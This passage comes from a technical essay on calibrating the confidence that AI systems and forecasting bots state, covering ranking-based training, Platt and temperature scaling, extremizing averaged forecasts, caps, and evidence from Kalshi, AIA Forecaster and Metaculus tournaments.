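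Luo and colleagues therefore trained directly for ranking, which they measured by the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). The AURC is the average of the error rates among the most confident answer, the two most confident, and so on up to the full set. With four answers, one of them wrong, it is 0.06 if the wrong answer is ranked last and 0.52 if it is ranked first. In their reward, an answer's confidence rank within the batch determines how many points it gains if right or loses if wrong. In a large batch, an answer more confident than half of the others gains or loses about 0.7 points, and one more confident than 99% of them gains or loses about 4.6.

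They compared this reward with the two that Damani and colleagues had tested, again on Qwen2.5-7B and questions that combine several paragraphs.

| Reward | ECE | AURC (lower is better) | Accuracy of the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% |
| With a Brier term | 0.05 | 0.51 | 53.5% |
| Ranking | 0.24 | 0.44 | 66.0% |

The best-calibrated model was not the best at choosing which questions to answer. On questions that all three models got right or all three got wrong, the model trained for ranking had an average confidence of 0.89 in its right answers and 0.52 in its wrong ones. For the model trained with the Brier term, the averages were 0.45 and 0.39.

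The advantage is less certain on the medical questions. The model trained for ranking answered 3.0% of the test questions and got 30 of 38 right (78.9%), while the one trained with the Brier term answered 1.4% and got 13 of 18 right (72.2%), missing the 75% target. One more right answer would have put the second model above the target. Both models would have left at least 97% of the questions to doctors.

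Small models do no better when builders require a guaranteed limit on errors. Shen used 200 answers from each of 22 combinations of model and question set to look for a score threshold above which the true error rate was, with 95% confidence, at most 20%. Only three combinations had such a threshold, and none did when the limit was 10%, even though Platt scaling had brought the ECE as low as 0.02. The AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.66 throughout, so most of the models' scores did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

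Part of the difficulty was that too few answers had been checked. Five errors in 100 answers is a 5% observed error rate, with a 95% upper limit of about 10.2%, and trying several thresholds makes the test even stricter. Gemma3-12B got 89.2% of the science questions in the test set right and still didn't qualify at the 20% limit. A model can therefore fail to qualify because it is unreliable or because nobody has checked enough of its answers.

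### Where the level still matters

The ranking argument works when someone chooses the threshold from past results. Luo and colleagues chose theirs from 1,272 questions with known answers. They needed past results as much as someone fitting a temperature would, but used them to adjust the threshold instead of the confidence.

Many thresholds are fixed in advance. Suppose a company has a person review every answer below 90% confidence. In the satellite-image test, about nine in ten of Gemini 3 Flash's runs would then go unreviewed, although about 15% of those were wrong. A correction that lowered their confidence scores to about 85% would send them all for review without changing their ranking. Shen similarly defends calibration because it lets a builder set the threshold from the error rate they will tolerate, though only for the type of question used in the calibration.

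A person reading one answer also depends on the confidence level itself. They see 97% beside a diagnosis and have no other answers to compare it with, so it doesn't help them that the system ranks its answers well.

Separate corrections for different groups of questions can improve the ranking, just as separate base rates can. In the maths results from the section on fitted corrections, Platt scaling for Llama-3.1-8B turned 90% into 38% on the hardest set and would turn 80% into 77% on one of the easier ones. The correction rightly moves a hard answer at 90% from above an easy answer at 80% to far below it.

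Luo and colleagues describe a practical tension between calibration and selection, and their table shows it, but the tension is mostly confined to training. A builder can train a model for ranking and then fit Platt scaling to its confidence. If the fitted slope is positive, the scaling keeps the improved order and brings the confidence values closer to the true frequencies.

### Is a lowered number honest?

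Suppose a model's own estimate is 99%, but its developer has told it never to state more than 95%. A reader who trusts the stated figure will be misled about the model, believing that it estimates its chance of error at one in 20 when its estimate is really one in 100. The 95% may still be more accurate than the 99%, if the model's 99% answers are right only 93% of the time. Defenders of caps usually consider only this accuracy, and not whether the model reports its own estimate honestly.

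A model can lower its stated confidence and still report what it believes. If it knows that 93% of the answers it gave with 99% confidence were right, and has no reason to think this case is different, then 93% is its considered estimate and stating it is honest. People do the same when they allow for their habit of underestimating how long a job will take. Telling the model its record is therefore better than only setting a limit. It also lets the model state 99.99% when it has checked a piece of arithmetic with a program. Training with a Brier term has a similar effect, since it uses thousands of past answers to adjust the estimate itself.

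The case is different when software changes the number after the model has produced it. If the model outputs 99% and the screen shows 93%, the company that runs the software is responsible for the 93%. Showing 93% is honest if the company discloses the change, for example by labelling the number "adjusted for past accuracy". A disclosed cap is honest too, because readers who know that the system never shows more than 95% can read 95% as "95% or more".

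Hiding the correction causes trouble even when the new number is more accurate. Many readers have heard that AI systems are overconfident and lower the number themselves. If the software applies a temperature of 2, 99% becomes 91%, and a reader who unknowingly repeats the adjustment ends up at 76%. The explanation beside the number may also still describe the answer as practically certain, so the reader sees two conflicting signals and can't tell which came from the model.

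A model trained only for ranking needs a label for another reason. Its reward depends on the order of its numbers, not their size, so the reward doesn't encourage it to write 80% when it has an 80% chance of being right. Even if no one has altered the numbers, showing them to users as probabilities would be misleading until someone has calibrated them.

Developers' own guidelines address these cases only in general terms. Kalai and colleagues describe OpenAI's as a "vague ranking" that puts a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. The ranking gives no threshold for how confident a model should be before it answers. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and transparent about its confidence. A secret instruction to state 95% instead of 99% might improve calibration but would violate transparency,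 while a model that lowers its estimate because of its record can satisfy both aims.

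## Whether the stated probabilities are too extreme or too timid

Lowering a system's confidence helps only if its confidence is too high. When a system assigns 70% to events that happen 84% of the time, the error adds 0.02 to its expected Brier score. Temperature scaling with T = 2 would turn the 70% into 60% and nearly triple that penalty. An underconfident system needs extremizing instead, which moves probabilities away from 50% or from a base rate.

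The case for extremizing comes from forecasting tournaments, where organizers average many people's forecasts. The average can be too timid even when every forecast is sound.

### Why averages of sound forecasts are too timid

If two people start from even odds on an event and each finds a separate piece of evidence that supports odds of 7 to 3, both say 70%, and their average is 70%. Someone who had seen both pieces would multiply the odds, get 49 to 9, and say 84%. On the log-odds scale, the average is only half as far from 50% as the combined evidence justifies. With five people and five such pieces of evidence, the combined evidence justifies 98.6%, and the average is only a fifth as far from 50% on that scale as it should be.

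*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* cites a proof that any weighted average of calibrated forecasts is too close to 50%. The paper also models how much a group's average needs to be extremized, or moved away from 50%. It needs more extremizing when the group knows more in total, and less when its members' information overlaps more. Under this model, extremizing an average is more likely to help than to harm whenever the forecasts differ. But the model assumes that every forecaster is calibrated and started from 50%, and neither assumption is safe for an AI system.

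*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) attributes the timidity of averaged forecasts to noise and missing information. Noise pulls the average toward the middle because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. Suppose the best estimate for an event is 95%, and three forecasters say 72%, 95% and 99.3%. The first and third are equally far off on the log-odds scale, but the low forecast misses by many more percentage points because there is more room below 95% than above it. The mean is therefore only 89%, while the median is still 95%.

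Missing information affects the median too. A forecaster whose evidence alone would justify 84% may say 70%, because evidence they haven't seen could point the other way. This caution is sensible for one person. But other members of the group may have some of the missing evidence, so the group's average deserves more confidence than a typical member's forecast.

Baron and colleagues correct for both effects by multiplying the log-odds of the average forecast by a number a, which is equivalent to temperature scaling with T = 1/a. In their example, a = 2.5 turns 70% into 89% and 90% into 99.6%. If forecasters have halved their log-odds to allow for missing information, a = 2 restores the original values.

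They then looked for the best value of a in data from the Good Judgment Project, the research team that won a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence agency. Nearly 2,000 people had made forecasts on questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by the end of 2011. For each of 80 questions with two possible outcomes, the researchers grouped the forecasters by self-rated expertise.

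| Forecasters | Average used | Best a | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More expert half | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert half | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert half | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert half | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The pattern fits the explanation. Medians needed less extremizing than means, since noise doesn't distort them in the same way. The more expert half's averages needed less extremizing than those of the less expert half, who presumably felt they were missing more information. Extremizing moved the less expert half's mean from the least accurate of the four averages to the most accurate.

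### The same forecasters one at a time

The project's individual forecasters were slightly overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analyzed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made on 344 questions over three years. On average, forecasters gave a 65.4% probability to the outcome they considered most likely, and that outcome occurred 63.3% of the time. The gap was 4.3 percentage points for people who worked alone without training and 0.7 points for those who worked in teams after an hour of training.

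Most of the small overall gap of 2.1 points came from the most confident forecasts. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time, but those made with 100% confidence came true only 84% of the time. The 100% forecasts were 7.8% of the total, so they account for about 1.2 points of the gap. A cap at about 90% would work better than temperature scaling, which can't fix this pattern because it would keep the 100% forecasts above the 95% forecasts, which came true more often.

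These people's individual forecasts therefore needed to be slightly less confident, and their averages considerably more confident. The individuals' overconfidence can also cancel out the timidity that averaging introduces. Suppose two people's separate evidence supports 70% each, but both are overconfident and say 84%. Their average is 84%, which is what the combined evidence justifies. A builder who corrected each forecast to 70% before averaging would get 70%, which is too timid.

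The cancellation depends on the two people having separate evidence. If both had read the same article, the right probability would be 70%, and the average of 84% would be as overconfident as either forecast.

### When an average needs shrinking

*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* shows how shared evidence can reverse the correction. In one example, two experts estimate the chance that a borrower will default. Both start from 50%, and each has seen two past loans. With these starting beliefs, an expert's estimate is the number of defaults plus one, divided by the number of loans plus two. The first expert saw two defaults and estimates 75%, and the second saw one and estimates 50%, so their average is 62.5%.

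If the experts saw four different loans, they saw three defaults between them. The right estimate is then 4/6, or 67%, so the average of their forecasts needs extremizing. But if one loan was in both samples, it must have been a default, because the first expert saw only defaults. The experts then saw three loans and two defaults between them, and the right estimate is 3/5, or 60%. The average now needs shrinking, although neither expert's forecast has changed.

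The same paper tested a method that learns from past data how to combine forecasts. Three statistical models predicted defaults on about a million home loans and defects in about 73,000 used cars. The method made their average forecast more extreme in 79.6% of the loan cases and 81.3% of the car cases. The log score improved only slightly, from 0.2347 to 0.2327 for loans and from 0.2966 to 0.2925 for cars. The published version, *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, covers more data and reports that the method made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data set. The method did this more often when the individual forecasts lay on both sides of the base rate.

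"Extreme" here means far from the base rate, not far from 50%. In Phoenix, where it rains on about 10% of days, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% forecast, even though it is closer to 50%. If several forecasters with separate evidence all say 30%, each has found signs of rain, so the combined forecast should be higher than 30%. Pushing the forecast away from 50% would lower it instead.

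The starting point also changes the answer in the example of the two people who both say 70%. If they had started from 90% instead of 50%, each would have found evidence against the event, and the combined forecast should be 38%.

### How far to trust the tournament gains

Baron and colleagues fitted each value of a to the same questions on which they measured the improvement, so their results overstate how much extremizing would have helped on new questions. They also left out a question that seemed misleading, on which the average forecast was on the wrong side of 50%. Extremizing makes the average forecast worse on questions like that, because it moves the forecast further from the correct answer.

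At least one forecasting expert has reportedly concluded from later data that the tournament gains were a fluke. This is plausible because extremizing tends to produce many small gains and a few large losses. With a = 2.5, an 80% forecast becomes 97%. This improves the Brier score by 0.04 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.30 if it doesn't, so the change helps on average only if such events happen more than 88.5% of the time. But even if the 80% forecasts are perfectly calibrated, a researcher who has 20 of them has about a one in five chance of seeing two or fewer misses, in which case extremizing will seem to help.

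As a check, the researchers removed one question at a time and refitted a, and the resulting values had a standard deviation of only 0.03 to 0.09. These figures understate the uncertainty, because removing one question barely changes the data. The jackknife, a standard method for converting such figures into a margin of error, multiplies them by about nine here. This gives a plausible range of roughly 1.5 to 3.3 for the more expert half's mean. The ranges for the other three averages also stay above 1, so extremizing probably did help that year, but the data don't show by how much. Even these ranges may be too narrow, because world events in a single year are often connected.

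Results from other forecasters are mixed. Baron and colleagues mention later cases in which the best value of *a* was below 1, presumably because the original forecasts were much too extreme. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* cites a finding that extremizing did little for teams of superforecasters, the tournament's most accurate participants, who shared information well. But in a newer set of superforecaster predictions, which *AIA Forecaster* used as a benchmark for its AI system, the best value was 1.72.

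Extremizing was only one part of the Good Judgment Project's success. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* lists 15 things associated with good forecasting, in rough order of importance and confidence. Combining people's judgments ranks tenth, below past performance, time spent deliberating and teamwork.

### Evidence that language models are overconfident

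*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market. All the questions resolved after October 1, 2025, so the models couldn't have learned the outcomes in training. The prompt included the question, its rules, and an instruction to be calibrated. The models answered yes or no and gave the chance of "yes" as a number from 0 to 100. The paper reports an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.120 and 0.395 and concludes that all five models were overconfident.

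The conclusion is probably right, but the reported error is probably too large. GPT-5.2 answered "no" to 231 of the 300 questions, yet it gave a number of 50% or higher for 299 of them. It seems to have stated its confidence in its own answer, while the researchers scored the number as the probability of "yes", so a confident and correct "no" counted as a serious error. The paper's other figures support this reading. When GPT-5.2 gave a number above 90%, only about 34% of the events happened, but about 72% of its answers were right.

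A fairer test is to compare each model's average confidence in its preferred outcome with the share of its answers that were right.

| Model | Reported ECE | Average confidence | Answers right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.284 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.298 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.395 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 |
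| Qwen3-235B | 0.297 | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 |

All five models are still overconfident on this measure, though Claude's gap is within the margin of error of about five points. The errors are larger at the top of the scale. Even Claude was wrong in 21% of the cases where its confidence was above 90%.

The mix-up matters when correcting such a system. If GPT-5.2 answers "no" and writes 90, a user who follows the prompt's definition will think the event has a 90% chance. Shrinking the number to 75% would still badly mislead the user. The right correction is to read the 90 as a 10% chance of "yes" before asking whether the forecast is too extreme.

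It also weakens the paper's finding that extended reasoning makes calibration worse. The main evidence was that GPT-5.2, which reasoned the longest, had the highest ECE. But Qwen3-235B has a slightly larger gap in the table, and the paper didn't compare any model with and without extended reasoning.

### Evidence that language models are too cautious

*AIA Forecaster* reaches the opposite conclusion about language models: "They hedge too much and are too cautious." It reports that a model often says 60% when 85% would be right. Its system runs OpenAI's o3 model ten times on each question, with each run searching the news independently. A supervising model then looks for disagreements among the runs and searches for facts that could settle them. The last step is Platt scaling with a slope of √3 (about 1.73) and no constant. This extremizes forecasts, moving them away from 50%, so 70% becomes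 81%.

Researchers compared several corrections on 498 questions from ForecastBench. The average of ten runs had a Brier score of 0.1140 before correction. The table shows the scores after correction.

| Correction | Setting chosen in advance | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on a different benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | not applicable | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
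| Straight line fitted to the probabilities | not applicable | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

The slope of √3 came from earlier theoretical work, so the gain from 0.1140 to 0.1076 doesn't have the weakness of the tournament results, where researchers fitted the parameter *a* to the test questions. The gain is also larger than the one from averaging the ten runs, which improved the score from 0.1182 for a single run to 0.1140. A slope fitted on a different benchmark achieved more than half of the improvement from √3. Most of the benefit came from forecasts between 20% and 40% and between 60% and 80%.

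The direct evidence that single runs hedge is much weaker. The report gives two examples of the model's reasoning. In one, the model estimated a 62% chance that a corporate bond index would rise over a month, then lowered it to 60%, which was reasonable because the historical rate was about 61%. In the other, it gave a swimming record a 98% chance of surviving, then lowered that to 97% because a major competition was about to begin. Both events turned out as the model expected, but the adjustments were small and the reasons for them were sensible.

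The scores provide better evidence. A single run's score and the averaged forecast's score differ by 0.0042, which equals the average squared distance between the runs and their mean. Its square root is about 6.5 percentage points, so the ten runs usually gave similar forecasts. Noise of that size would lower an average that should be 85% to about 84%, whereas a slope of √3 is the right correction for a system that gives 73% when it should give 85%. Runs that agree so closely probably found much the same information, so differences in evidence can't explain much of the shortfall either. Most of the caution must already have been present in the individual runs.

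Caution may not be the whole explanation, though. A slope of √3 also lowers 10% to 2%. If a benchmark has many questions about unlikely events, and a model gives 10% to things that happen 2% of the time, then extremizing away from 50% improves the score by moving forecasts toward the base rate. The model's mistake is overreacting to weak evidence, and extremizing away from the base rate would make it worse. Platt scaling without a constant can't distinguish these cases from real hedging.

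Leaked answers could also make a system look timid. When researchers test a system on past events, a search sometimes returns a page that reveals the outcome, so the system is right more often than it would be in real use. The AIA researchers estimated that about 1.65% of search results contained such leaks. Removing every response that their detector flagged raised the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161, so leaks don't explain the result.

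### How both findings can be true

Access to search is probably the most important difference. The models in the Kalshi test had to forecast events in late 2025 without news. *AIA Forecaster* reports a similar test on 64 live market questions, in which its own system had a Brier score of 0.100 with search. Without search the score was 0.361, worse than the 0.25 a forecaster gets by always saying 50%. A system that scores above 0.25 would benefit from moving its forecasts toward 50%. A system that needs extremizing when it has the news can therefore need shrinking when it doesn't.

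The system's own correction may have contributed to that bad score. Extremizing with a slope of √3 turns a mistaken 70% into 81%, so a correction that helps an informed system makes the errors of an uninformed one worse. Builders should switch off extremizing when the search tool fails.

The type of question also matters. On ForecastBench, the version without search still scored 0.123, perhaps because many of the questions are about slow-moving facts, such as chess ratings and sports records, which a model can answer fairly well from general knowledge. The Kalshi questions were mostly about sports, politics, entertainment and companies, and the models got only 64% to 69% of them right, compared with 60% for always answering "no".

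How researchers ask for a probability can also change whether it is too extreme or too timid. The Kalshi prompt asked for an answer first and then a number, which encourages a model to give a number that supports its answer. The Good Judgment Project had its forecasters give a probability for every possible outcome, totaling 100%. Moore and colleagues cite research in which this method produced better-calibrated judgments than asking about a single outcome.

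Averaging probably explains little of the difference between the Kalshi and AIA results. The Kalshi test used single answers and the AIA system averages ten, but those ten runs agree closely. Averaging would matter more for a group of different models with different sources, because their information would overlap less.

Both papers suggest the same cause for opposite errors, though neither tests its explanation. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* proposes that people who rate a model's answers during training reward confident-sounding ones. *AIA Forecaster* says that training on human ratings probably teaches models to hedge.

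### The models of 2026

Newer models don't share a common direction of error either. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok on all 104 matches. About a day before each match, each model searched the web and gave probabilities for a win by either team and for a draw. All four were underconfident in their top pick. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.068 for Gemini to 0.116 for Claude, which was right 66% of the time with an average confidence of roughly 55%.

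This is weak evidence that the models are timid in general. With 104 matches, the margin of error on each model's accuracy is about nine points, and the calibration errors were only about seven to twelve points. The four models also chose the same outcome in 92% of matches, so they aren't four independent tests. Favourites did unusually well, too. Teams with about a 62% chance according to the bookmakers' odds won 78% of the time, so the bookmakers also looked underconfident. The models' forecasts followed those odds very closely, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. A builder who made football forecasts more extreme because of this tournament would be assuming that favourites will do as well in the next one.

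*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) averaged the football forecasts of seven model versions and found that the averaged probabilities were not consistently too extreme or too timid. If the models had each been calibrated and had used separate evidence, their average should have been clearly too timid. So either the models relied on much the same evidence, or they were individually overconfident and averaging roughly cancelled the error. The models also rated their overall confidence in each forecast, and accuracy rose from 49.8% in the least confident group of forecasts to 73.1% in the most confident.

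In science forecasting, the stated probabilities are mostly too extreme. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found that all the models it tested were overconfident when they answered yes-or-no questions about future research or predicted dates. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were fairly well calibrated. The models also favoured particular answers, with GPT-4o leaning toward "no" and GPT-5.4 toward "yes". Correcting such a lean requires a constant term, as in Platt scaling, because neither shrinking probabilities toward 50% nor extremizing them away from it can remove the lean.

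Models can be most overconfident about their own abilities. In a study of mathematical conjectures, Khaitan and colleagues found that a model was overconfident in all five bands of stated probability, even though it had chosen the problems itself. On average it gave itself a 62% chance of success, but its true success rate was probably below 19%, even allowing for bad luck.

The right correction depends on both the model and the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro was somewhat underconfident about football matches but clearly overconfident in Sánchez's chart-reading test, so a temperature fitted to its chart answers would have made its football forecasts worse. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash needed opposite corrections on the same test of satellite images.

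An overconfident system could also become timid if the builder adds search, averages more runs or asks for a full set of probabilities. The builder should fit the correction to the final number that users will see, after any averaging, and refit it after any such change. The fitted slope will show whether the numbers are now too extreme or too timid.

A system that needs extremizing may still need a cap. Extremizing with a slope of √3 turns a 95% forecast into 99.4%, which is rarely justified given the risk of a misread question. Even if 99.4% were right, capping the forecast at 97% would add only 0.0006 to the expected Brier score. The AIA system gained most from extremizing forecasts in the middle of the range, so its builders could have capped the most confident forecasts and kept nearly all of the benefit.

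## Whether the errors are rare blunders or general exaggeration

A builder who knows that a system is overconfident still has to find out where its errors come from. Suppose three systems are each right on 91% of the answers they give at 99% confidence.

One system sometimes mistakes an open question for a settled one and states 99%, but its lower numbers are accurate. A second blunders on about one answer in six at every level of confidence, and those answers are right only half the time. The third never blunders but always exaggerates, giving log-odds twice as large as they should be. The table shows how often each system's answers are right.

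| Stated probability | Errors only at the top | One answer in six is a coin toss | All log-odds doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| 80% | 80% | 75% | 67% |
| 60% | 60% | 58% | 55% |
| Correction that fits | Cap at 91% | Linear shrinkage, one sixth of the way to 50% | Temperature scaling, T = 2 |

An 80% answer from the system that blunders is right 5/6 × 80% + 1/6 × 50% = 75% of the time. An 80% answer from the system that exaggerates is right 67% of the time, because 80% means odds of 4 to 1 and the right odds are 2 to 1.

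To choose between these corrections, a builder needs to check predictions made with moderate confidence, because the two systems look identical at 99%. Applying T = 2 to the system that errs only at the top would turn every accurate 80% into 67% and add 0.018 to its expected Brier score on those predictions. Capping the system that exaggerates generally would leave its 80% predictions unchanged when they should be 67%, which carries the same penalty.

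About 80 answers at 80% confidence are usually enough to distinguish a true accuracy of 80% from one of 67%, but distinguishing 80% from 75% takes more than 500. Until the builder has that many, linear shrinkage is the safest choice for these answers. It turns 80% into 75%, which scores at most 0.007 worse than the right correction, whichever system the builder has.

Answers given with more than 99% confidence can also help distinguish rare blunders from general exaggeration. If a system exaggerates by doubling its log-odds, its accuracy keeps rising with its confidence, and its 99.9% answers are right 97% of the time. A system that blunders on one answer in six levels off at just below 92% accuracy, however confident it gets. The human forecasters in the Good Judgment Project looked more like they were blundering, since their 100% forecasts came true less often than their 95% forecasts.

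Real systems can both blunder and exaggerate, and a builder can fit the two errors together:

q = (1 − b) × s + b × 0.5, where L(s) = a·L(p)

Here *b* is the share of blunders and *a* is the slope that corrects the exaggeration. Temperature scaling is enough if the best fit has *b* near 0, and linear shrinkage is enough if *a* is near 1. With *b* = 0.05 and *a* = 0.8, a stated 99% becomes 95% and a stated 80% becomes 74%.

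### Blunders in forecasting bots

In a synthesis of 11 of its own analyses, Metaculus (2026) notes that builders of the bots in its tournaments repeatedly describe bots that mistook an open question for a resolved one and then submitted near-certain forecasts. Such blunders always occur at the highest confidence levels and don't affect forecasts made with moderate confidence, so they are the best case for a cap.

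The spring 2026 builder whose bot's biggest loss came from misreading a date convention told Metaculus that they had also tried temperature scaling on multiple-choice questions. They dropped it because it seemed to take too much probability away from the outcomes that happened. Widening the bot's numeric forecasts also seemed to hurt calibration. General corrections would have these effects if most of the bot's forecasts were already about right and a few were badly wrong.

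A cap on yes-or-no probabilities can't help with some other blunders. After the second-quarter 2025 tournament, one builder told Metaculus that their biggest loss came from getting the millions wrong on a numeric question, so the bot's whole range of estimates was in the wrong place. The closest equivalent to a cap for numeric questions is to spread a few percent of the probability over every value the question allows, which is linear shrinkage applied to a numeric forecast.

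A blunder can also lose a bot fewer points than missed questions do. The builder of nostreambot, the best open-source bot of fall 2025, traced a loss of 80 points to a single bug with units, but the bot lost about 150 points by missing ten questions altogether.

Treating a blunder as a coin toss is a simplification, since most tournament questions don't have even odds. In the second quarter of 2025, 80% of the yes-or-no questions resolved no, so a forecast unrelated to its question would have been right 20% of the time if it favoured yes and 80% of the time if it favoured no. If one forecast in six was such a blunder, forecasts of yes at 99% would come true 86% of the time and forecasts of no at 99% would come true 96% of the time. A builder might conclude from those figures that the bot leaned toward yes, when it had only blundered in a tournament where most answers were no. Shrinking each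 forecast's probability of yes one sixth of the way toward 20% would correct the confidence of both kinds of forecast, while a symmetrical cap would leave confidence in yes too high or confidence in no too low.

### Two surveys of bot builders

Builders' anecdotes can't show whether caps help overall, but comparing bots that use them with bots that don't might. Metaculus surveyed 39 builders after its fall 2025 tournament and reports that 11 of the 29 prize winners among them (38%) capped their forecasts.

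Among the winners, capping separated the better scorers from the rest more clearly than any other practice. It correlated with score at r = +0.48, and a correlation at least this strong would appear by chance about once in 200 times if capping and score were unrelated (p = 0.005).

The result is weaker than it looks because it was the strongest correlation among the many practices the survey covered. The next survey tested 33 features. If the fall survey tested about as many and none of them mattered, there would still be about a 15% chance that at least one would reach a p-value of 0.005.

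The winners' ranks are also weaker evidence for capping than the correlation is. Seven of the top 15 winners capped their forecasts, compared with four of the other 14. If capping had no connection with rank, a gap at least that large in favour of the top 15 would appear about 27% of the time. Much of the correlation therefore probably depends on the scores of a few bots. The correlation also covers only winners, so it leaves out any capped bots that did too badly to win a prize.

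Builders who cap their bots' forecasts may also do other things that improve the scores. TomL2bot, whose builder capped its forecasts to avoid large losses from occasional overconfidence, came eighth in the second quarter of 2025 with 3,288 points. Metaculus' own bot running the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came eighteenth with 1,535. But TomL2bot's builder also averaged several forecasts, reviewed the bot's output by hand and had written the original prompts for Metaculus' bots while working there. It is unclear how much of the difference came from the cap, and the margins of error on the two bots' average scores overlap.

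In spring 2026 the correlation disappeared. Metaculus compared survey answers with average scores for bots that had forecast at least 100 questions, which left about 41 bots for most practices. The correlation with score was −0.03 for capping and −0.30 for extremizing. Other findings from the fall were also weaker in the spring.

| Practice | Correlation with score, fall 2025 | Correlation with score, spring 2026 |
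|---|---|---|
| Capping forecasts | +0.48 (winners only) | −0.03 |
| Calculating explicit base rates | +0.38 (winners only) | +0.02 |
| Number of research sources | +0.42 | +0.19 |

The most striking results from a small survey usually look less striking when the survey is repeated, because they were partly due to luck.

No result in the spring survey was statistically significant after Metaculus adjusted for its 33 tests. The adjustment raised the p-value of the correlation for extremizing from 0.055 to 0.365. For the strongest result, a correlation of +0.42 for using GPT-5.4 to make the final forecast, the p-value rose from 0.007 to 0.238. The respondents also weren't typical of participants, because prize winners had to answer the survey. Of the 48 builders in the analysis, 62% had won a prize, compared with 28% of all participants.

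The spring result is no stronger evidence against caps than the fall result was for them. With 41 bots, a measured correlation of −0.03 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.33 to +0.28. The range for the fall result is about +0.14 to +0.72, so a true correlation of around +0.2 would fit both seasons.

A useful cap might not produce even that much. In the example from the section on caps, limiting a forecast to 97% reduced the loss on one blunder from 460 points to 120. Saving 340 points over the 297 questions of the spring tournament comes to about 1.1 points per question, before subtracting the points the cap loses on forecasts that come true. If the bots' average scores have a standard deviation of eight points and half of the bots cap, a 1.1-point advantage would produce a correlation of about 0.07 between capping and average score, and a survey would need about 1,600 bots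 to detect it reliably. In a season when no capped bot blundered, capping would slightly lower scores.

The survey question also doesn't distinguish between very different caps. A builder who limits forecasts to 99.9% and one who limits them to 90% both answer yes, even though the first cap has little effect and the second lowers a great many justified forecasts.

A much better test would score the same forecasts with and without a cap. Each bot would be compared only with itself, so differences between builders wouldn't affect the result. The test would also show which limit works best, and whether the gain came from one disastrous forecast or from many small corrections. Anyone could run it on the bots' original forecasts for the second quarter of 2025, which Metaculus published. *AIA Forecaster* compared corrected and uncorrected versions of the same forecasts and found that extremizing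 helped. That is stronger evidence than the survey's correlation of −0.30, because the builders surveyed differ in many other ways.

### What recalibration gained

Metaculus applied Platt scaling, which it calls logistic recalibration, to forecasts that bots had already made in the first two quarters of 2025. According to Metaculus, the average Brier score improved by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. Both improvements were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

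Metaculus gives no slope or constant in its synthesis, so the improvement doesn't show whether the correction raised or lowered the bots' confidence. *AIA Forecaster* gained 0.006 by moving forecasts away from 50%, but an overconfident system could gain as much by moving them toward 50%.

The size of the gain is more informative, because it implies that the early-2025 bots had a substantial error somewhere. The expected Brier penalty is the squared distance from the true rate, so an improvement of 0.016 means that a typical forecast moved by about √0.016, or 13 percentage points, such as from 80% to 67%.

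Rare blunders can't explain an error that large. If a share b of the forecasts are blunders no better than coin tosses, the right correction moves each forecast by b × |p − 0.5|, which is never more than b/2. A typical move of 13 points would require b to be at least 25%, even if every forecast were 0% or 100%. If the forecasts were less extreme, a third or more of them would have to be blunders. The bots must have had a more general fault, such as exaggeration, timidity or a lean toward one answer.

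A bias toward yes is a good candidate to explain the gain that Metaculus found. One builder in the second quarter of 2025 said this bias had been a major issue for their bot in the previous quarter. They stopped submitting any forecast above 50%, but later regretted it because bots that answered those questions correctly overtook theirs. If a bot's forecasts average 33% on questions that resolve yes 20% of the time, lowering all of them by 13 points would improve the Brier score by about 0.017, which is roughly the gain that Metaculus found.

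In that case, the correction makes some forecasts less confident and others more confident. It moves a 70% forecast down to 57%, which is closer to 50%, and a 30% forecast down to 17%, which is further away. A builder who read the result as proof of overconfidence and shrank every forecast toward 50% would make the second one worse. Anyone who publishes a recalibration result should therefore include the slope and the constant.

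The average also covers bots of very different quality. In the second quarter of 2025, some of the 96 bots still ran GPT-4o, and Metaculus' own GPT-4o bot came 82nd. So a large average gain could come mostly from weak models that few builders would now use.

### A correction that changed the winner

In 2024, Phan and colleagues tested a forecasting system on 177 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. According to Metaculus, the system had a Brier score of 0.0999, slightly worse than the human crowd's 0.0952. Platt scaling then improved the system's score to 0.0934, slightly better than the crowd's.

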